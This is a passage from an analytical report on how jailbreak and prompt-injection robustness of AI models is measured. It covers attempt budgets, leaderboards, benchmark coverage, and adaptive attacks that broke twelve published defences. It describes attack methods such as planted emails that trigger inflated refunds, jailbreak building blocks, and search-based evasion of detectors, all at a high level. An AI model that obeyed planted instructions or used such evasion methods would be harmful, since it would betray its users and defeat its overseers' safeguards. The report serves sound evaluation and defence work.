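With its strongest safeguards on, Opus 5 lost none of the 129 browser scenarios described earlier. To find how high the true rate could still be, let q be the share of similar scenarios that an attacker would break within the ten attempts allowed. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that all 129 hold is (1 − q)^129. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

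q = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

If none of n trials succeeds and n is reasonably large, 3/n gives nearly the same answer. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. To get a bound of 0.1%, an assessor would need about 3,000 independent scenarios with no successes.

Attempts at the same scenario are not independent, as the clustering of Opus 5's unprotected failures showed. A scenario that resists the first attack is more likely to resist the next nine, so those nine add less information than nine new scenarios would. Treating all 1,290 attempts as independent would therefore make the bound too low, at about 0.23%.

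Small counts above zero are uncertain too. The 95% interval is about 5% to 15% for Opus 5's 11 losses in 129 unprotected scenarios, and about 4% to 13% for Sonnet 5's nine. The test doesn't establish which model loses more scenarios.

All of these bounds assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks that matter, but the scenarios weren't chosen that way. Random sampling requires a list of possible attacks and a rule for picking from it. Anthropic chose its environments for the quality and visibility of their attacks. People who work together also tend to share ideas about what a good attack looks like. If 129 test emails to the shop's assistant all hide their instructions in the message body, a perfect score doesn't measure how the assistant handles attached invoices, and a confidence interval doesn't account for that omission.

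The test may overstate the everyday risk, because professionally written attacks are probably harder to resist than most of what arrives in a shop's inbox. It may also understate the risk from a determined attacker, who doesn't choose attacks at random but keeps looking until he finds one that works and then uses it repeatedly. The 2.3% is best read as the minimum uncertainty, before allowing for any attack that the team didn't think of.

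### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish an estimate, the figure a test produces, from an estimand, the quantity the figure is meant to measure. To compare attack success rates, they require that the estimands be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and that each rate be a valid measurement of its estimand. A biased judge violates the validity condition. If the tests allow different numbers of attempts, the comparison lacks coherence even when the judge is accurate.

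They compare the mistake to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one. The new drug could look better only because its patients were followed for one year less. A larger trial wouldn't help, because it would only make the same wrong comparison more precisely.

One study reported success rates of 89% for a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, both against Llama 2 13B Chat. GCG refined a suffix over 500 steps for each request, then one reply was sampled for the judge. Generation Exploitation left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control randomness in the model's output. It sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model selected the most promising one for the judge.

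The 31% estimates how often one reply succeeds, and the 89% roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 does. With a 1% chance of success per reply, 392 independent replies would include at least one success 98% of the time. GCG might still be the weaker attack, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts as well, using suffixes from different points in its search.

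They also reran the repeated sampling on two Llama 2 models. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the output became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly higher, which is enough when the attacker can try 49 times. Most of the success that the original study had credited to the settings came from the extra attempts.

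Repeating a plain request is a surprisingly strong rival to elaborate jailbreaks. When unaltered requests were each sent to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times under a very random setting, 83% of them succeeded at least once. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks on the same model had reported 88% for the best and less than 60% for most. The 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable because the judges differed, but a new jailbreak's success rate means little unless it is clearly higher than the rate from repeating the plain request.

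Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks reversed when they changed how many replies each could use. On the Vicuna model, rewriting a request beat DeepInception by 32 percentage points when rewriting could use up to 25 replies and DeepInception only one. When both could use at most five, DeepInception led by 50 points. The change also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the reversal isn't purely an effect of the number of replies.

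In the Gray Swan results, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Both models faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts and no added safeguards. The fall from 63% for Opus 4.5 to 2% for Opus 5 is much weaker evidence of progress. Both figures are correct, but the first allows 100 attempts and the second 15, and they come from different sets of attacks. For a single attempt, the rates are 4.7% and 0.2%, but the attacks still differ.

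Some comparisons hold even when attackers get different numbers of attempts. Anthropic points out that one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). The mismatch favours Sol, because 14 more attempts against it could only widen the gap.

### Cost to break: FAR.AI's leaderboard

Instead of choosing a budget, an assessor can measure how much time or money an attacker needs to succeed. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes models whose jailbreak time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, although every system in the study was eventually jailbroken. FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, measures the attacker's cost in dollars.

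For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These include fictional framings, false claims of authority, encodings that disguise the request and scripted follow-up messages. The blocks combine into more than 100 million variants. The team drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer composed another 500 by hand.

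The test covers five domains of misuse: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each domain has 72 harmful requests, half technically specific and half openly malicious. A variant was first tried on eight requests in a domain and advanced if it worked on at least half. It then had to work on half of 24 other requests, and finally on 75% of all 72. Timm and colleagues call a variant a universal jailbreak if it passed this last stage in at least one domain.

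| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random variants | From 500 expert variants | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found (estimated above $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found (estimated above $14,200) |

The test set-up seems unlikely to explain the large difference between the models. The team ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning levels, which usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, and first screened the two models that resisted the attacks at a medium reasoning level. The automated judge missed about a quarter of the successful attacks that people identified in a check, so the real counts for Grok and Gemini may be higher.

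The dollar figures need more care. The $58 is what the team spent on the random search against Grok, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so the report also estimates the expected cost of finding the first. The calculation is approximately:

cost = price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate

Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and one candidate in 50 is a universal jailbreak. The attacker screens each candidate on eight requests, then tests the one in ten that pass on the 95 more needed to confirm that they work reliably. That averages 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, so testing 50 candidates costs 50 × 17.5 × $0.02 = $17.50. Without screening, running all 103 requests on every candidate would cost $103. The report's full formula also gives a higher cost when the successful candidates are minor variations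 on one idea.

On this measure, a first universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to describe a $58 attack on Grok that worked in every domain tested. It also gives $24 for Grok's cyber domain, where the technical report estimates $206, but the $24 appears to be the average cost per jailbreak found, not the cost of a first universal jailbreak.

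The $14,200 is a lower bound on an attacker's average cost, calculated using the rule of three, not the amount FAR.AI spent before giving up. With no success in 1,000 random variants, the true share of universal jailbreaks among such variants is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker would need to test at least 333 candidates on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives the bound. Because the bound applies to the average, a lucky attacker could succeed on the tenth candidate and pay very little.

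The rule applies better here than to the browser scenarios, because these variants were drawn at random from a defined collection. But 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000, so the collection could still contain that many working jailbreaks, and the result covers only attacks that these building blocks can make. The bound is the same for every model and domain where the search failed, including Grok in biology. It seems to reflect the size of the search more than any model's resistance, and it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

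FAR.AI's headline that costs vary "over a hundredfold" compares the $58 average with this bound on an expected cost. If both figures are the expected cost of a first jailbreak, the ratio for Grok runs from about 70 to 140, depending on the domain. That is still very large, and the ranking of the models stayed the same under every change Timm and colleagues made to their assumptions. The difference between models matters in practice because an attacker whom one model refuses can try another.

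Cost is a flawed measure of security, partly because it depends on the price of using the model. If a developer halved its prices, its model would appear half as secure. The estimates also leave out the cost of FAR.AI's tools and the attacker's time. The 75% threshold hides partial failures, because a jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests for help with explosives would not count, even though it would be useful to an attacker. The team checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate enough to help.

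The leaderboard mainly helps the shop choose a model. FAR.AI sent its attacks directly to each model as chat messages, with no agent tools, and didn't test indirect injection.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. Under the standard, a developer should deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered combination of the listed jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard.

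FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because failing it is more informative than passing. The attacks are cheap and accessible, and several developers already stop them with publicly described defences, such as separate input and output filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning. A model that fails therefore lacks protection its developer could have added, while passing shows only that a model resisted this collection of attacks. Version 1.0 leaves out dynamic attacks, which repeatedly revise a prompt in response to the target's replies, because running them across so many variants and requests would cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models, so the omission matters most for the two models that passed.

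FAR.AI plans to add new models as developers release them and to raise the standard as attacks improve. The July results don't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing its own offline tests and a programme of internal and external testing. Sol already has the best possible score on version 1.0, so that version could show if Astra were less robust than Sol, but it couldn't confirm an improvement.

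## Fixed test sets: how they are built and what they leave out

FAR.AI's leaderboard is a static test, meaning the assessors choose the attacks before they see how a particular system behaves. Many published scores for jailbreaks and prompt injection come from static tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes benchmarks as traditionally being fixed test sets that people reuse to keep results comparable. Every system faces the same attacks, retesting after a model update costs little, and attacker fatigue can't explain why one system did better than another. But the score reflects only what the builders put in the test.

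### AILuminate: the same requests with and without a jailbreak

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, published version 0.5 of a jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. As Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, explain, it extends an older safety test called AILuminate, which sends models hazardous requests without any jailbreak. The text version works like this:

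1. The testers take requests from AILuminate, which cover hazards such as violent crime, privacy and hate. Half the design is a matter of voice, with some requests from a naive user and others from someone who knows the subject and asks explicitly.
2. They send the requests unaltered. A fixed group of judge models labels each reply as violating or not violating the rules. The share of non-violating replies is the safe rate, which gives the system a baseline grade on a five-step scale.
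3. They apply publicly known jailbreaks to requests from the same hazards. Some wrap the request in a ready-made template, others disguise it with an encoding, and others add text that a computer search has found.
4. The same judges label the new replies, and the same scale gives a second grade.
5. The testers subtract one safe rate from the other, for each hazard and overall.

Goel and colleagues call the result the Resilience Gap:

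Resilience Gap = safe rate without attack − safe rate under attack

If the shop's support assistant replies safely to 95% of the plain requests and 70% of the jailbroken ones, its gap is 25 percentage points. Another assistant that scores 60% and 55% has a gap of 5 points, because it already answered many of the plain requests unsafely. A buyer who saw only the gaps would pick the second assistant, which is less safe on both kinds of request, so reports need to show the two grades beside the gap, as the benchmark's reports do.

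Subtraction also removes part of the judges' error. If the judges recognise a share TPR of the violating replies and wrongly flag a share FPR of the safe ones, the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues gives:

reported gap = (TPR − FPR) × true gap

With a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, a true gap of 25 points would appear as about 21. The same judges could distort a single success rate near zero much more. This estimate of the gap assumes, however, that the judges are equally accurate on plain and jailbroken replies. Jailbroken replies are often odd, with harmful advice inside a story or a garbled translation, so the judges' error rates on them may well differ.

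Version 0.5 is a draft that MLCommons released to check the method. It covers only open-weight models, which others can download and run, and it reports the results anonymously, so the shop couldn't look up a model it was considering. The shop could run the procedure on its own assistant and, as Goel and colleagues suggest, set a maximum gap for each hazard before release. They planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, so anyone who quotes an AILuminate jailbreak grade should give the version.

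### AgentDojo: a user task, an injected task and two checks

To test injection, an assessor also needs somewhere for the attacker to hide text and something for the agent to do. AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Narisetty and colleagues tried Progent, supplies both in simulated workplaces. VentureBeat puts its size at 97 tasks. AgentDojo has no shop, but its method would turn the support assistant into a test in five steps:

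1. The builder makes a copy of the assistant's surroundings, with a fake inbox, order records and payment system.
2. The builder writes a user task, such as summarising the morning's mail, and a program that checks whether the agent completed it.
3. The builder writes an injected task, such as paying a stranger 180 euros, and a second program that looks for the payment.
4. The builder picks a place where an outsider could write, such as the body of an email, and puts the attack text there.
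5. The agent receives the user task and works until it stops. Both programs then inspect the outcome.

*How We Evaluate Model Risk*, from the security company Snyk, describes one way to do the fourth step. Snyk puts placeholders in its test data, and when a tool returns one to the agent, the testing software can replace it with the attacker's text. The agent therefore sees the attack only if its task leads it to that data. If it never opens the email containing the placeholder, the software records a failed attack even though the agent had nothing to resist, so a careful assessor also counts how often the agent read the attacker's text.

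With both programs, the assessor can report utility under attack alongside the attack success rate.

Pairing every user task with every injected task makes a test set grow quickly. Twenty user tasks and five injected tasks make 100 cases, and rewording the attack adds hundreds more, but the set still covers only five attacker goals. The same tasks can also be used with attacks that change. For example, researchers also run AgentDojo with attacks they revise against a particular agent, which usually succeed more often than fixed ones.

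### Two injection leaderboards side by side

Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. According to iAfrica, which drew on a TechCrunch report, the attack success rate within 15 attacks on the tracker's indirect injection benchmark was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

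PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, ranks 22 models on the same kind of attack. PromptArmor sells AI security services. It took professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark. An automated process then inserted attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's analysts had discovered.

| | Gray Swan's tracker | FrontierBreach |
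|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Agent tasks with instructions planted in outside content | Long professional tasks adapted from GDPval |
| Source of attacks | Public red-teaming contests | Attack chains found by PromptArmor's analysts, then generalised by software |
| Attempts | 15 | 5 |
| Number of cases | Absent from press reports | Apparently 210 |
| 95% interval | Absent from press reports | ±2.2 to ±7.1 points, depending on the model |
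| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Close behind the two Gemini models | 10.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Not ranked |

The figure of 210 cases is an inference from PromptArmor's leaderboard, where every percentage matches a whole number of successes out of 210 and the intervals are about as wide as that many cases would produce. Fable 5.2 would then have lost 21 cases, Argon nine and Carbon five. PromptArmor labels the results "k=5", which normally means that a case counts as lost if any of five attempts works. But 42 cases with five separate attempts each would also make 210. If PromptArmor did that, the figures are rates per attempt, and the intervals are probably too narrow, because attempts at the same case tend to succeed or fail together.

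Both leaderboards put the two Gemini models first and Anthropic's behind them, with Kimi K3.1 Pro far below. They rank Argon and Carbon in opposite orders, but Gray Swan's gap is 0.2 points and PromptArmor's is probably four cases, too small to show which is better. On FrontierBreach, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came third at 7.6%, between the Gemini models and Fable 5.2, though its interval overlaps with both Argon's and Fable's.

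The percentages themselves are harder to compare because the attempt budgets differ. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* describes Gray Swan's budget as 15 *different* attacks, so it isn't one text sent 15 times. If those attacks succeed independently, the rate within 15 puts limits on what the rate within five would have been:

1 − (1 − rate within 15)^(1/3) ≤ rate within 5 ≤ rate within 15

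For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the limits are about 29% and 64.7%. PromptArmor's 50.0% falls between them, so either test could be the harder one for that model. The same is true for Carbon, whose limits are 0.8% and 2.5% and whose PromptArmor figure is 2.4%. Argon's limits are 0.8% and 2.3%. Its PromptArmor figure of 4.3% is higher, but the lower end of that figure's interval, 1.4%, is between the limits.

Attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 10.0% of cases on FrontierBreach. In July, only 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts on the injection benchmark that Anthropic had built with Gray Swan and others, even though that was three times as many attempts as on FrontierBreach. Longer tasks may make planted text harder to recognise, or PromptArmor's attacks may be of kinds that the July benchmark lacked. Anthropic may also have worked harder on the weaknesses its own benchmark exposed. PromptArmor changed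 both the tasks and the attacks, so the scores don't show which of these explanations apply. July's figures also aren't directly comparable with December's, because Gray Swan has since published results from version 2.0 of its injection benchmark.

PromptArmor says FrontierBreach achieves the leading attack success rates on frontier models from every provider and is the only known benchmark to succeed at all against Gemini 4 Carbon. The second claim may have been true when PromptArmor wrote it, but Gray Swan's 2.5% success rate against that model now contradicts it. Gray Swan's rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro is also higher than PromptArmor's, although it comes from three times as many attacks. A high success rate has some value in a benchmark, because a test that every good model passes can't rank them. But it isn't evidence that the test is realistic, and a security vendor benefits from alarming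 results.

According to iAfrica, Gray Swan found open-weight models generally more vulnerable than closed ones. One exception is xAI's closed model Grok 4.5, which had the worst rate on the FrontierBreach leaderboard at 91.4%. FAR.AI also found Grok 4.5 the easiest to jailbreak of the four models it tested, so the FrontierBreach result is less likely to be a quirk of PromptArmor's test.

Gray Swan's tracker also includes fixed jailbreak tests, which measure how well 54 models' safeguards hold when someone seeks help with chemical or biological weapons. Of the models released in November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra failed in 1.4% of chemical cases and 2.9% of biological ones, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon failed in 5.7% and 6.2%. These rates are for one attempt, so they aren't comparable with the injection rates, which are for up to 15 attempts.

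### Coverage is not the number of attacks

Coverage is the range of relevant attacks that a test samples. For the support assistant, this includes attackers' possible goals and techniques, the places where their text could enter, and the language and format of that text. A test with thousands of items can still have poor coverage.

Suppose an assessor sends the assistant 1,000 planted emails. Of these, 990 use one technique, a false claim that the user's task is finished and a new one has begun, and the other ten use a second technique. The assistant ignores all 990 and obeys all ten. The assessor reports a 1% attack success rate, even though an attacker who knows the second technique succeeds every time. Reporting the rate for each technique separately would have exposed the problem.

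Repetition on this scale seems to be common when software writes the attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) covers research from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and Sweden's KTH on two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. On 560 practice tasks against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks, then tested both copies against three kinds of attack that neither had seen.

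In its worst result, the copy with the larger collection lost 19 of 40 tasks, while the other copy lost 11. The eight-task gap could partly be luck, and the researchers had chosen those 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. But the copy with the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups they tried. The researchers attribute this at least partly to tools that find one trick and keep rewording it. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but the checks compare wording, and RL-Hammer's developers reported that RL-Hammer could pass them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

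The experiment concerns training, not scoring, but if rewordings add little to what a model learns, an assessor probably learns little more about the model by testing with them. Vendors who advertise a test with thousands of successful attacks should therefore say how many techniques those attacks represent.

### Goals close to the user's task

A test may also leave out some of an attacker's possible goals. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou argues that static benchmarks create a false sense of security, partly because their builders define the harmful behaviours in advance. Zou is from Gray Swan and has a commercial interest in the subject, but good evidence now supports this part of his argument.

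*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies injections whose intended output closely resembles a correct answer. In its example, a user asks a model to write a workshop announcement from planning notes that give the time as 10 a.m. An attacker who can add text to the notes might tell the model to abandon the announcement and print a taunt, or to write the announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. A model could learn to reject instructions that obviously abandon the user's task and still follow the second one, because the result looks like what the user requested.

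They call the second kind a near-target injection. Formally, they start from a correct outcome y and choose a measure of how far other outcomes differ from it. The set of near targets is:

near targets = {outcomes within distance ε of y} ∩ {outcomes that are incorrect or harmful}

The first condition keeps the goal close to the task. The second excludes harmless variations, such as a paraphrase of the announcement. The distance doesn't measure harm, since one changed digit in an account number could do more harm than a page of nonsense.

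To build their benchmark, NTBench, Gong and colleagues gave a language model legitimate tasks with accepted answers. The model proposed altered outcomes and wrote instructions meant to cause them. Some outcomes contained an error, while others were harmful in themselves, such as an accurate announcement that also revealed the organiser's private phone number. People and other models checked that the proposed outcomes were wrong or harmful. Each system tested also did every task without an attack, so that its ordinary mistakes wouldn't count as successful attacks.

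The team tested seven models on language tasks from ten datasets and on agent tasks from AgentDojo and a newer benchmark, AgentDyn. They allowed three attacks per task, both for near-target attacks and for comparison attacks that pursued fixed goals. Near-target attacks succeeded more often overall against every model in both settings. On the language tasks, the increase was 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points for incorrect outcomes and 1.7 to 17.3 points for harmful ones.

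Meta-SecAlign-70B was trained specifically to resist prompt injection. The fixed-goal attacks succeeded on 3.2% of language tasks, but attacks seeking a harmful outcome succeeded on 18.4% and attacks seeking an incorrect one on 36.7%. Nobody had revised any of these attacks to target the model. A buyer who relied on the 3.2% figure would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability to the other attacks.

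These rates may not apply directly to a real product. The model that wrote the attacks was given the user's request, the original material and a correct answer, which a stranger emailing the shop would not have. Its instructions were also tailored to each task, so part of the increase may come from better wording rather than the closeness of the goal. A wrong starting time is also usually less harmful than a stolen file, so the smaller increases for harmful outcomes are probably a better guide to serious damage.

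However, some of the missing knowledge is easy to guess because businesses repeat the same tasks. Suppose the shop owes a customer 40 euros for a broken kettle, and her complaint contains hidden text that makes the assistant refund 140. The assistant pays the right person, for the right order, with the tool it is meant to use, and the amount is below the cap. A test in which every injected task sends money to a stranger would miss this attack, and a filter trained on that test might miss it too.

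### Languages and formats nobody sampled

AILuminate's text requests are in English, so its grades are no evidence of how a system handles a customer who writes in Polish. Each test consists of one message and one reply. Cisco's researchers criticise this format in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* because real attackers persist. The separate track for requests that combine text and images is at an earlier stage and covers fewer hazards, attacks and systems.

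The shop can estimate how much omitting other languages from the test set matters. Suppose 60% of its mail is in English, and planted instructions in English succeed 2% of the time. If the success rate in the other 40% is the same, the overall rate is 2%. If the success rate in the other 40% is 20%, the overall rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. An attacker who notices the difference will avoid English and succeed 20% of the time.

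Formats raise the same problem. Customers send photographs of broken kettles and scanned receipts, and either could contain text that the model reads. New styles of attack also appear after a test set is finished. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, warned at the tracker's launch that attackers now use long, code-like passages, which models mistake for genuine instructions. A test set built before that style spread would contain few examples of it, so its scores would still look reassuring.

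### When a keyword search passes the test

Many applications use a detector, a program that reads incoming text and flags planted instructions. To measure one, an assessor needs a set of attacks and a set of innocent messages. The score can be misleading if the attacks share stock phrases that the innocent messages lack.

A test set might contain 100 attacks, 90 of which include a familiar phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and 100 innocent messages without it. A program that only searches for the phrase catches 90 attacks and raises no false alarms, so it labels 95% of the messages correctly. A sophisticated detector that gets 96% is hardly better. In the shop's inbox, both might miss a polite, well-disguised request for a refund and block a customer who asks staff to ignore her previous email.

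Assessors can guard against this with little effort by running the keyword search and publishing its score next to the detector's. They can also add harder messages, both attacks that avoid the stock phrases and innocent messages that contain them. If the detector's lead over the keyword search grows on these messages, the detector has learned something more useful than a list of phrases.

False alarms can keep an agent from completing its task when the detector controls what the agent sees. According to Help Net Security, the detector PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, along with the data the agent needed from it. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than the researchers' own defence, but the agent completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time. A test set of isolated, labelled messages would measure the detector's accuracy but not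 how often the agent completes its task.

### Private and public test items

If a benchmark's items are public, they can end up in the next model's training data. This may happen by accident, since training data includes large parts of the web. The model then learns to resist those particular texts, and its score improves even if a new attack of the same kind still works. To check for such leakage, an assessor can write new items using the original method and compare the results. A model that fails 1% of the public items and 9% of equally difficult new ones was probably trained on the public ones.

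AILuminate's safety test deals with leakage by using two sets of requests, a practice set for developers and an official set that MLCommons holds back. Version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark takes its requests from the practice set, and its jailbreaks are public too. Using public material was reasonable for a draft, but it makes the grades weaker evidence. It could also distort the Resilience Gap, because training on the plain requests might raise a model's baseline and widen the gap, while training on the known jailbreaks would narrow it.

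Gray Swan keeps its test items private but lets anyone examine and reuse the results under a Creative Commons licence (Gray Swan, 2026). Outsiders can therefore recalculate an average, but they can't read an attack to check whether it is realistic, repeats another or was scored correctly by the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues found the ordinary questions among another study's "harmful" requests only because they could read the requests.

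Private items also become less private with use. To test a model that runs on its developer's servers, the assessor has to send the attacks to those servers, where the developer may be able to log them. Gray Swan draws its attacks from public contests, so the contestants already know the ones they wrote.

A benchmark's owner can get some of the benefits of both approaches. It could let an independent assessor read the private items and publish an opinion on them, and it could release old items when it replaces them. It could also publish a hash of the test set before using it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so an auditor could later confirm that nobody had swapped difficult cases for easier ones. The records that Goel and colleagues recommend for auditors also include hashes, along with the prompts and replies, the exact attack settings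 and the version of the judges.

Private items seem better to us for ranking new models, because developers have strong reasons to improve a public score and many ways to do it without improving security. The shop can also write its own test emails based on its inbox, in its customers' languages and with the amounts it usually refunds. No developer will have trained on them, and the shop can check every one. The set would be small, though. By the rule of three, if no attack succeeded in 100 emails, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

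## Adaptive testing: automated attackers

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on how the system responds. A fixed set of 100 test emails can show that the shop's support assistant ignores those emails. But an attacker who doesn't get a refund with the first complaint can write a different one, and an adaptive test tries to account for such further attempts.

Adaptive attackers vary widely, so an adaptive attack success rate means little unless the review also states what the attacker knew, what feedback the attacker got and how many queries the budget allowed. A stranger emailing a shop's support assistant can guess that it has a refund tool, learns only whether the money arrives, and can perhaps send a few dozen emails before somebody notices. An assessor working for the shop can read the system prompt and the filter's settings, inspect every tool call, and send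 thousands of emails to a copy of the assistant overnight. A failed attack by the assessor is much stronger evidence that the assistant is secure than a failed attack by the stranger.

Researchers also use "adaptive" in two senses, which *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes. A "defense-adaptive" attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it, while an "iterative-adaptive" attacker keeps querying the target and refining the attack. Someone who reads a filter's documentation and writes one clever email is only defense-adaptive. Damianakis and Psounis built an attacker, AutoPI, that is only iterative-adaptive. It is given the user's task and the attacker's goal but no information about the defences, and after each attempt it gets the agent's visible transcript and a record of whether the attack worked.

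### Propose, test, score, revise

An automated attacker generates candidate texts, plants each one where the agent will read it, scores what the agent did, and uses the scores to write the next batch. It repeats this until an attack works or the budget runs out.

If an attacking program scores its attempts only as "refund paid" or "no refund", it can't tell which early failures to build on. Some attackers therefore use a second model to judge how close each failure came to succeeding. An email that got the assistant to look up the stranger's order would score higher than one the assistant ignored. Two attacks in the PIPETTE experiments work this way, and each made about 250 attempts per task.

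Nasr and colleagues sort adaptive attacks into four families:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internals to calculate which changes of wording should help. They need full access to the model and are still unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model, rewarding it when its texts work.
- Search keeps a collection of texts and has a language model alter the most promising ones.
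- Human red-teamers revise their attacks by hand.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*: twelve defences, attacked again

In October 2025 the same team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied these methods to 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. The team picked the attack it expected to work best against each defence and checked the successes by hand to rule out errors by the judge.

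| Defence | How it works | Automated attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Search | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
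| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags attacks | Search | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags attacks | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret | Reinforcement learning | Bypassed in every case |
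| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | Search | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Meta-SecAlign had reported a 2% rate against fixed attacks on AgentDojo. With search, the rate in the same setting was 96%.

Tests of the MELON defence give a rough measure of how much an attacker gains from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON flags it as caused by planted text. Without knowing how MELON works, the search still found attacks that worked 76% of the time, because some texts happened to trigger the tool call only in the first run. When the team gave the attacker the full details of MELON, it soon found texts that had different effects in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

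Nasr and colleagues warn that the numbers aren't comparable across defences. The attack on StruQ only had to make a model print a fixed phrase, while the attack on MELON had to make an agent carry out a malicious action. The underlying models differed too. PIGuard's 71%, the lowest figure in the table, is therefore not a sound reason for a buyer to choose it. The detectors also produced more false alarms on harmless data than the other defences did.

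The rates also don't measure how hard the attacks were. The team gave its attackers a lot of computing power to find out whether each defence could be broken at all. In the detector tests, the attacker also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger emailing the shop would never see. The team still thinks detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. So the study is strong evidence against claims that these defences are robust, but a poor guide to how often a shop using one would lose money.

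### Measuring the gap

The PIPETTE team had earlier run both fixed and adaptive attacks against seven of the defences in the table, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026). For each defence, they recorded the highest success rate among the fixed attacks and the highest among the adaptive ones. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones across the defences. On Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

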